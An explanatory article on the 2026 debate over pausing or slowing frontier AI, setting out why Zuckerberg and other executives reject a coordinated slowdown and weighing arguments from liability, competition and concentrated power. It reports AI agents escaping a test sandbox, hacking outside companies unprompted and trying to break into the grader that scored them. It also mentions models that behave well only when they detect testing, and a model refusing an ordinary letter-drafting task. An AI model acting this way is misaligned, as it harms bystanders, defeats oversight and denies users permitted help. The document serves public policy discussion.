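# Why Meta's Leaders and Other AI Executives Reject a Pause in AI Development

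## What calls to pause or slow AI were these executives answering?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed him within days, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, did not back him, and told a conference in San Francisco on 15 September that companies should run as fast as they can. By the next day Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, had also refused to back Amodei, arguing that each company must see to the safety of its own technology, as ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls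 for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported.

Calls to pause or slow frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, go back to March 2023. Many of their supporters fear that AI capabilities are improving faster than alignment, the work of making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. They worry that some company will train a system that people can no longer direct or shut down. The proposals range from a six-month halt to an open-ended ban, and Amodei, whose essay started the September quarrel, opposes a general pause.

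### What people mean by a pause

A pause stops the training or development of models above some level of capability, either for a set time or until some condition is met. In a coordinated slowdown, which is milder, several companies or countries continue training but agree to develop frontier AI more slowly than they could. In a unilateral pause, one company decides to hold back its own model without waiting for anyone else.

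A company that stops alone falls behind every rival that carries on, so its managers may keep going even if they would prefer that everybody slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An agreement would solve the problem, but competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves, somebody has to check that each party keeps its word, and a deal among American companies does not bind Chinese ones.

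A unilateral pause needs no treaty or inspector. According to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (26 September 2026), Zuckerberg accepted that individual firms could pause development over safety concerns but resisted a slowdown across the industry. Most leading developers have a safety framework that is supposed to guide such decisions. This is the company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

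Delaying a model's release is a weaker step than delaying its development, because the company can still run the model internally, test it, and use it to build the next one. A delayed release deals with the danger of customers misusing the model, but does little about the danger of the model's own behaviour inside the company. The worst known incident of 2026 began inside a company's own tests.

### Six months in 2023, a ban in 2025

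The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every key actor. If the labs did not agree to one quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. The labs were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading lab stopped for six months.

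Amodei still thinks that letter was a mistake, or at least premature. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so in his view researchers would have had little use for the extra months. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a halt in 2023, but anyone who makes it must also say when extra time would become useful. Amodei says it is useful now, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

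The same institute published a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably and strong public support. This would be a pause of no fixed length. The statement names no model as the dividing line, as GPT-4 had been in 2023, and does not specify who should enforce the ban, though in practice only governments could. It bore directly on Meta, which had set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs a few months before.

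### The summer of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. Without being told to, they hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, a unilateral pause that came after the damage.

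Amodei emphasized how the agents had worked together. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. He concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that a more capable group of agents with the same flaws could take over much of the internet's infrastructure within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is untested, while the incident itself is better established. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In late September, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

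On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading labs published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 had signed by the next day. They were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They added that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

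The signatories asked Washington to support international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world deliberately set the pace of automated AI development. The letter does not specify when a slowdown would start, how long it would last or what would trigger it. The blogger thezvi, who reprinted and endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signatories wanted to prepare for later coordination and were not asking anyone to change speed immediately. He thought the request was deliberately narrow so that people who disagreed about the size of the danger could all sign. Among the signatories, Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but wanted a plan in case it was. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban,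 in the near future.

Some critics found the letter too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean a few escaped models or human extinction, and that readers would assume the first. The letter's request about a slowdown was very mild, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies.

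The pressure rose again in September, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In its newsletter that month, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, described a surge of public attention to AI risk.

### Amodei's plan and its sequel

In his September essay, Amodei said he wanted a slower pace because of the OpenAI incident and his belief that models helping to build their successors had made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer. He proposed three steps, each for a different party to carry out.

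1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
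3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and anyone can verify compliance.

The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and OpenAI made the same commitment, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Their role is to check whether a company is keeping to limits on speed, because such limits do little good if nobody outside the company can tell. The slowing itself comes from the agreement among companies, the part that Zuckerberg and Huang rejected.

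Amodei did not say how long the slowdown should last, but he wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In the terms above, he was asking for a coordinated slowdown.

The White House response included no slowdown. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". Basu reported that it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Meta and Nvidia could therefore sign something close to Amodei's first step while their chief executives still opposed the rest of his plan. Amodei also signed, and told reporters that the accord was only a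 start.

On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with five principles. Companies at or near the frontier would have to admit embedded evaluators and assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers could block a release or even internal training. Models that crossed set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security could not go ahead. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement by making a company wait, after training a significantly more capable model, before using it to improve the next one.

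Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new model can work on the next one, a figure that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, took from Reuters. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete about four generations of models a year, however quickly its models did the research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would allow about 26 generations a year. Its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during the wait. The 14-day wait is therefore a weak limit on its own, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei regards it as a small first step.

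Amodei still opposes a general pause. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might develop the technology first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The blocking power he proposes would let a regulator pause one company's model if it failed a test, but he rejects a halt that would apply to everyone regardless of test results.

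Anthropic also delayed its own next model. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, no incident prompted the delay, and the company will extend it if the work is not done by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is indeed nearly half of a three-month lead.

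### Who refused

Jensen Huang has run Nvidia since he co-founded it in 1993. The company sells the chips that much of the industry uses to train its models, and doesn't compete with Anthropic or OpenAI to build the best model. On 14 September, the day before he appeared in San Francisco, Huang was on stage in Los Angeles when President Trump phoned. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump called the growing concern about AI a "hoax", Slashdot noted.

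Yann LeCun responded by mocking Amodei on social media. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. He joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2013 to build its AI research laboratory and later became its chief AI scientist. In November 2025 he announced that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. While at Meta he spoke as one of its senior scientists, though often only for himself, and his statements from 2026 do not represent the company's position.

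Zuckerberg, who founded Facebook in 2004 and still controls the company, is the one who can speak for Meta. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) placed him closer to Huang than to Amodei. Most of his senior AI staff joined recently. Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, became chief AI officer in the summer of 2025. Fortune (2025) described his hiring at the time as part of a superintelligence spending spree. By July 2026, Shengjia Zhao was chief scientist, Dawn Song was a vice president of AI research, and Summer Yue was director of alignment and risk.

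Zhao, Song and Yue all signed "Pacing the Frontier", as thezvi noted. Seven weeks later their chief executive, Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because the signatories wanted the tools for slowing down and left open whether anyone should use them. But the people responsible for Meta's research and alignment work had endorsed the view that companies are under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, which Zuckerberg's alternative requires them to do.

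## Why does Mark Zuckerberg say each company should set its own pace?

Zuckerberg thinks competition will push labs to build safe models. In a post on X on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train at whatever pace safety requires, and can decide to do so on its own. He had published a longer version of this argument on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he signed, and he added to it in an interview with NBC News in late September.

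### The argument, step by step

The post is a list of remarks more than a proof, but the remarks fit together like this:

1. People will not want agents that are misaligned with them and don't do what they ask, so a lab that neglects alignment will lose customers.
2. A lab whose models cause harm faces "significant liability".
3. Each lab therefore has a strong incentive to train its models safely.
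4. Each lab can act on that incentive by itself. It can delay a product, bring in outside evaluators and decide how to use its computers.
5. Each lab will therefore go at a safe pace, and the industry needs no agreement.

The post only implies this conclusion, but Reuters quoted Zuckerberg as telling NBC, "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination."

Zuckerberg cited Meta as evidence that a lab can act alone, since it had held back its personal agent, Muse, for several months to work on safety and security. He said Meta's AI division already uses independent evaluators in several areas and that other labs could do the same. He also wanted a larger and more diverse range of evaluators. Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, took this last point as a dig at Anthropic, whose critics accuse it of favouring evaluators with close links to the company.

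A lab's incentive to make its models safe could be outweighed by a stronger incentive to finish sooner. Zuckerberg's argument therefore assumes, though he did not say so, that a lab expects to lose more from an unsafe model than it expects to gain from speed. He came closest to saying this when he wrote that trust and alignment are becoming the capabilities that set one agent apart from another, so any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind. If he is right, safety work helps a lab get ahead, and there is little tradeoff between safety and speed.

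In the NBC interview, Zuckerberg said that a lab that sees issues should take the time it needs internally, which could include pausing development. He thought there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right". He wanted developers to concentrate on understanding what users want and handling their information discreetly, rather than on catastrophic scenarios.

This is a weak trigger for a pause because the company has to find the problem first, and then its managers have to act on it. OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed the warnings they had before the July hacking.

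Zuckerberg had been more open to coordination in August. In the Meta essay he wrote that labs should carefully watch any AI engaged in recursive self-improvement, and that at any sign of harmful behaviour "we should coordinate and adjust appropriately". He also favoured an industry-wide version of a new procedure at Meta, in which independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' escape three weeks before the essay, which mentions a security incident at Hugging Face, one of the companies the agents hacked. He did not explain what would count as a sign of harmful behaviour, but evidently he did not think this did, perhaps because the agents were taking a test and not improving themselves.

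### What customers notice

People notice when an agent disobeys them. In August, Zuckerberg gave the example of a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school because it treated standardized testing as unethical. A customer can switch to another product the same day after a refusal like that, or after an agent books the wrong flight or forwards a private message. The demand argument is sound for faults of this kind, and no treaty is needed to make companies fix them.

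Zuckerberg's argument from customer demand is weaker for rare harm to strangers. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July were not working for a customer, and the companies they hacked were bystanders. Nobody comparing products could have seen the fault in advance. Zuckerberg himself wrote in August that the most dangerous scenario would be labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. He was worried about concentrated power, but his argument from demand also doesn't apply in that scenario, because customers can't influence a model they never use.

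Zuckerberg's definition of alignment makes it harder to justify letting each company set its own pace. In the Meta essay, he defined alignment as helping each person achieve their own goals rather than Meta's, within legal and safety boundaries. The market will reward companies for helping users achieve their goals. But an agent that helps a fraudster is also aligned with its user, and the people it defrauds don't pay for it. Their protection has to come from the legal and safety boundaries, which paying customers may well find a nuisance.

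He also argued that people won't adopt agents they distrust, so once billions of people use and scrutinize personal agents, labs will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. Early adoption has been fast. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts within a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*.

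Use on that scale is a real test because, with 10 million users, even a one-in-a-million fault will turn up somewhere. It is much less useful for finding a fault that appears only when a model has an opportunity that never arises in ordinary tasks, such as access to the system that grades it.

Demand can also reward harmful features. In August Meta agreed to pay some $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of US state attorneys general that it had misled consumers about the potential harms of its platforms to children and teenagers. The states alleged that Meta had designed those platforms to be addictive to young users. The settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true, but if they were, the harmful feature was the one that kept customers coming back. Reuters noted that the agreement would also require a daily usage limit for teenagers and stronger age checks, terms that came from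 lawsuits rather than a loss of customers.

Business customers have lawyers and security teams, and they have some reason to care about harm to third parties because they may have to pay for it. A bank whose agent hacks a stranger, for example, may end up in court alongside the lab. Independent evaluators could help ordinary buyers too, by publishing what those buyers can't see for themselves. But pressure from business customers applies less to Meta than to its rivals. Zuckerberg describes Meta as the company primarily focused on building AI for individuals, while most other labs sell to companies and governments. Independent evaluation works only if evaluators run comparable tests at every lab and can publish bad results, which requires some of the coordination he says the industry doesn't need.

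### What liability can reach

Liability could address harms that customer demand doesn't, because people can sue a company without having bought anything from it. The youth settlement shows that liability can hurt a company financially. Meta's profit for July to September was $9.86 billion, almost 50% below investors' expectations, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). A shortfall of that size gives managers a reason to listen to their safety staff.

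The $18 billion settlement equals about 26 days of Meta's sales, based on the revenue Gerut (2026) reported for the same quarter in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. Meta can pay that, but it could not pay for a disaster costing $10 trillion, more than 500 times as much. *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) quotes a description of Meta as a $1.5 trillion company, but its shares would be worth far less once it faced claims that large.

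Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay what it owes. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can lose only what it owns, so it will treat any larger harm as if it were equal to the value of its assets. It therefore takes too little care and does too much of the dangerous activity. It also has too little reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

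Gabriel Weil, a law professor, applied this reasoning to AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes that courts award punitive damages when a model does limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, so that the company pays for the risk it created while it still can. He would also require AI companies to carry liability insurance.

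The July incident did little economic damage, so ordinary compensation would be small, however alarming the agents' behaviour was. Under Weil's proposal, a court could add damages for the harm that might have happened. Zuckerberg's argument would be considerably stronger in a country with such a law, although even there nobody would be left to sue if humans went extinct.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a lab can release a model now or spend another three months making it safer. Waiting would cost the lab $5 billion and cut the chance that the model causes a $10 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.9%. Under strict liability, a court would make the lab pay for the disaster however careful it had been, but the lab can pay at most $1 trillion.

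The expected saving is the cut in the chance of disaster multiplied by the loss:

- For society: 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion.
- For the lab: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.

If a delay would cost a lab $5 billion and bring society an expected benefit of $10 billion, the lab ought to wait. But if only $1 billion of that benefit goes to the lab and the other $9 billion goes to other people, the lab will release the model now, even if its managers have estimated the danger perfectly.

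Some changes to the numbers would make Zuckerberg right, in the sense that a lab looking only at its own money would choose to wait:

| Change to the invented example | Lab saves by waiting | Waiting costs the lab | Does it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $5 billion | No |
| The lab can pay up to $6 trillion | $6 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| Waiting cuts the risk by 0.6 points | $6 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
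| Waiting also cuts the chance of a $50 billion scandal by 10 points | $6 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| The lab pays only if careless, and a court would call it careless not to wait | $10 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| Rivals wait too, which makes waiting cheaper | $1 billion | $0.8 billion | Yes |

A lab would have to be about four times the size of Meta to pay $6 trillion. Insurance could in principle raise what a lab can pay, though no insurer could pay $10 trillion, and an insurer would want to inspect the lab before setting a premium. But as Shavell showed, a company has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay, so the law would have to require insurance.

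Zuckerberg's argument is strongest when safety work also helps a company avoid scandal. The same monitoring may catch both an agent that leaks a customer's email and one that tries to escape, so a lab that wants to avoid embarrassment also gives the public some protection against catastrophe. A company that saw the July breach interrupt OpenAI's training has good commercial reasons to tighten its own tests. The argument fails for safety work that helps only in rare cases, such as checking whether a model behaves well just because it has recognized that it is being tested.

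Concern for reputation gives a company only a limited reason to be careful, too. A company that has already lost everything in court has no reputation value left to lose. An accident at one company can also damage the others. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees described how American nuclear operators responded to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They knew that another accident at any plant could ruin them all, so they set up a joint body to inspect one another. Fear for their reputation made them more careful by leading them to coordinate.

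The row about carelessness assumes a different legal rule, negligence, under which a careful lab pays nothing. A lab that waits therefore avoids its entire expected bill of $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion). Shavell found that judgment-proof companies behave better under negligence for this reason. But a court must first decide that a careful lab would have waited, and courts base that partly on what is normal in the industry. If no lab waits, a victim will struggle to show that waiting was normal. An agreed safety standard would make it much easier to show that a careful lab would have waited, so liability would work better alongside an agreement than in place of one.

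The estimate of the danger matters as much as the incentives. If waiting cut the risk by only 0.01 points, a delay costing $5 billion would bring society just $1 billion in benefits, and releasing at once could be right for everybody. Zuckerberg may believe something like this. He told NBC that a lot of the rhetoric about AI "is filled with doom" and that he was quite optimistic. That would be a consistent reason to oppose a slowdown, but he would have to argue that the danger is small, which he can't do just by pointing out that companies dislike being sued.

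Executives also have motives besides money. They and their families would have to live through a disaster like everyone else, and some would wait even if it lost them money. This is a fair reply, but it depends on the character of whoever runs each lab, while the post's argument relied on customers and courts.

### When a rival does not wait

The last row of the table gives figures for the prisoner's dilemma between the labs. In this invented example, a joint delay is worth the $0.8 billion it costs each lab, but no lab would pay $5 billion to delay alone. A joint delay also reduces the danger more. If one lab holds back and a rival releases an equally dangerous model, the first lab has reduced its own legal exposure, but the public is not much safer.

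Customers would lose something in a joint delay. But at a conference on the day of Zuckerberg's post, Amodei suggested that customers would still have plenty to do with existing models. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted him as estimating that companies use only 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value. This is a rough guess, and Amodei himself proposed the slowdown, but if it is roughly right, most users would lose little by waiting a few months for the next model.

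Zuckerberg's description of the AI industry suggests that a company would lose a lot by waiting alone. In the August Meta essay, he wrote that AI is likely the most competitive industry in history, that rivals copy innovations within months, and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". Someone who believes this should expect labs to be very reluctant to give up two months. He was arguing against government policies that slow American labs, but the same reasoning applies to a lab that delays voluntarily.

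Meta held back Muse for more than two months, and Anthropic put off its next training run without waiting for a deal. These delays support Zuckerberg's position because they show that a lab can pause on its own despite competition. But a lab might still not wait as long as safety required, especially if that meant a year and a rival was about to overtake it.

Barmann (2026), criticizing the post in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, saw a simpler motive, which is that Zuckerberg doesn't want anything to stop Meta from catching up with its competitors. Meta does have a commercial interest here, but whether a slowdown would help or hurt the company depends on its design. Limits that slowed every lab equally would leave Meta behind, while limits on only the very best models would let it catch up. In the second case, Zuckerberg would be arguing against his own commercial interest.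 Even if his motive were selfish, that would not make his argument wrong.

### Where Meta's computing power goes

In his post, Zuckerberg also wrote that one of the best ways to develop AI safely is to commit the "significant majority of compute" to serving people rather than to racing towards recursive self-improvement. Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run models. He wrote that Meta has made this commitment and that other labs can too.

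Neither the post nor the August essay gives a percentage, a starting date or a way for outsiders to check the claim, and Meta does not appear to have released a breakdown elsewhere. The claim also leaves unclear what counts as serving people. Training a better model for Muse users serves people, but that model may also help Meta's researchers build its successor.

The August wording was less reassuring than the September wording. In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg wrote that labs and cloud companies should build enough compute to give recursive self-improvement the amount needed "to remain competitive", with the significant majority still going to people's own goals. Meta has therefore promised only to use less than half of its compute for recursive self-improvement, which doesn't cap the total amount. Gerut reported that Meta's capital spending had nearly doubled in a year. If its compute doubled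 as well, the amount available for self-improvement could double without any change in the split.

The essay also gives a reason to doubt that a majority is enough. Zuckerberg warned that a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times or more intelligence from the same electricity. It could then overpower everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute. If a lab gave such a system 1% of its machines and the system kept the gain to itself, that 1% would do slightly more work than the other 99% combined. A commitment to the "significant majority" would guard against this only if the people's share also got most of the efficiency gains, and someone would have to make sure that it did.

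Goodman argues that superintelligence for everyone will never happen if Meta and the other giant data-centre companies monopolize the compute, and that Zuckerberg ignores this source of power. Her objection is about who owns the compute, not how Meta allocates it, but it also bears on Meta's pledge to use most of its compute to serve people. Because Meta owns the compute, it decides what serving people means and can change its mind.

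Competition also makes the pledge harder to keep. In September Zuckerberg wrote that a lab that neglects alignment will fall behind. Five weeks earlier he had written that any lab that does not let its AI direct a "substantial amount" of compute towards self-improvement "will inherently fall behind", and he called this a dilemma. If both statements are true, competition rewards the race he warns against as well as the safety work he relies on. His answer in August was that Meta, the other frontier labs and the cloud companies must "collectively" build enough compute to stay competitive while reserving most of it for people. If a rival instead devotes most of its compute to self-improvement, Meta will have to raise its own share or risk falling behind.

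## Would slowing the leading labs put too much power in few hands?

Zuckerberg also thinks restraint can itself be dangerous. He argues that if the strongest AI systems stay inside a few companies or governments, those few will have power over everyone else, however good their intentions. He has made versions of this argument since 2024, when he used it to explain why Meta gave its models away.

### The argument from 2024 to 2026

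In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, the largest model it had built, and Zuckerberg published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that open source would stop power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". By open source he meant open weights, which let anyone download a trained model, run it and modify it. On misuse, he argued that if everybody had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could keep criminals in check because they would still have far more computing power.

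A year later he was more guarded. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter he signed on 30 July 2025, promised to bring superintelligence to everyone, but warned that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, saw this as a shift. She also noted that he had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in capabilities might make open release unsafe.

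Meta's August 2026 essay turned the argument into a general theory of safety. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He says the same of hacking: one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would fix their software. He doubts that a single system could be good to everybody, because people's values conflict and the system would have to favour some over others. He would rather have many agents with different owners, and several labs whose models have different values, all checking one another.

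It follows that a lab that trains a powerful model and does not release it is building something nobody else can check. Zuckerberg repeated the point in September to the journalist Alex Heath, in Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*. According to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he complained of labs "training more advanced models, and then not even releasing them". He named no company, though Heath's next question mentioned Anthropic and OpenAI.

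### Slowing down and holding back

Zuckerberg's complaint is about models that a lab has finished and not released. A slowdown in development is a different thing, and it can have the opposite effect. If a lab improves its models at a steady rate and releases each one after a fixed delay, its lead over the public is:

lead = speed of improvement × delay before release

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a lab gains 2 points a month on some scale of capability and releases each model after 3 months:

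| What the lab does | Points gained per month | Months before release | Lead over the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as now | 2 | 3 | 6 points |
| Trains more slowly | 1 | 3 | 3 points |
| Holds models back longer | 2 | 6 | 12 points |
| Does both | 1 | 6 | 6 points |

A slowdown therefore widens the gap only if the delay before release grows by a larger factor than the speed of progress falls. But progress may not be steady. If models start to improve their successors, each month of delay will widen the gap more than the last, and a lab could get very far ahead between releases. People who fear concentrated power have a good reason to want limits on such rapid progress.

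Amodei asked in September for slower improvement in capabilities, which is the second row. His November plan is more mixed. Its compulsory wait would stop a lab from using a new model to build the next one, but the lab could still sell the model to customers from the first day. That would remove an advantage the lab has over the public. The plan would also let regulators block releases, which would give the lab an advantage if it could keep using the blocked model internally. Amodei would let regulators block internal training too, but a weaker law that covered only releases would produce the outcome Zuckerberg fears.

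Labs are already holding models back without any agreed slowdown. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic consider their companies' strongest unreleased models too dangerous to release. It also reports that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but a private company was briefly the only one to know about it, which gives some basis for Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power.

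A lab with a model it can't safely release could release it anyway, keep it and train a stronger one, or stop training until it has made the first one safe. Zuckerberg's argument is a strong objection to keeping the model and training a stronger one, but not to stopping, which some of the employees want and which he accepts when a single company chooses it.

His argument is better on the question of who would run a coordinated slowdown. On 30 November Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with labs proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Somebody has to set those thresholds and judge the proofs. If the leading labs do it, they can write rules that suit themselves, and if a government does it, officials gain some control over the most powerful technology in the country.

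The US government used such a hold in June 2026, when it blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that LeCun, speaking at a trade fair in Paris, compared the block to banning the printing press. The block restricted access without slowing anyone's research, but it shows how quickly a state can cut people off from a model they reach through a company's servers.

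Still, Zuckerberg would give governments a head start too. In August he proposed that labs give officials partly trained versions of new models so that they could secure critical systems before the public got access. He conceded that government might have "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems. So he accepts that some people will have stronger AI than others for a while, but he disagrees with Amodei about how long that should last and whether a fixed rule should decide it.

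### What a slowdown would do to the companies behind

Meta is not clearly among the leading labs. Zuckerberg told Heath that Llama 4, Meta's 2025 model generation, was "off the trajectory that we needed to be on" when it launched. According to The Next Web, he would not commit himself when asked whether Meta's next large model, codenamed Watermelon, would reach the frontier.

The design of a slowdown matters a great deal to a company behind the leader. Suppose the leader is 12 points ahead and both companies gain 2 points a month. If a rule halves only the leader's speed, the follower catches up in a year. If it halves both speeds, the follower stays 12 points behind and needs 12 months instead of 6 to reach the leader's current level. A fixed ceiling on capability would be better for followers, since the leader would reach it first and have to wait there. None of these rules would obviously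 put more power in few hands, and a ceiling could leave more companies at the top than there are now.

Followers lose more when the leaders withhold models, because they learn a lot from what others release. They do this partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Zuckerberg defended distillation in August on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", but outsiders can't observe a model that a lab keeps to itself. Meta therefore has a commercial reason to object to withholding in particular, besides the one Zuckerberg gives publicly.

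### Do the warnings serve the people who give them?

LeCun attributes Anthropic's support for restraint to Amodei's desire for control. On 22 November 2026 he wrote on X that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2 to make open models illegal and stay in control. Faisal (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* that LeCun also said Amodei left OpenAI because he wasn't going to have control there.

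David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, objects on more economic grounds. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry bending regulation to its own benefit. He wrote that outside evaluators and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In July he had already said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" from open models, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026).

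Anthropic certainly has a commercial interest in this debate. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei asked everyone to slow down while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic sold those shares in November in an $81 billion offering. A business that adopts an open model may no longer need to pay for Claude, and Anthropic has never released an open model. Masnick (2026) recounted in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that when Nvidia organized a letter defending open weights in July, OpenAI and Google didn't sign at first but later did, leaving Anthropic as the one major holdout.

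The GPT-2 story is weaker evidence than LeCun suggests. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was a senior research manager, announced a language model with 1.5 billion parameters but at first released only a smaller version, because it feared a flood of false news. 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a later test in which Cornell researchers scored the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The full model got 6.91, and a version half its size, already public, got 6.72, so withholding the full model probably protected nobody. But OpenAI was a non-profit that sold no language models at the time, and it released the full version that November, so the delay looks more like a mistaken precaution than a plan to outlaw competitors.

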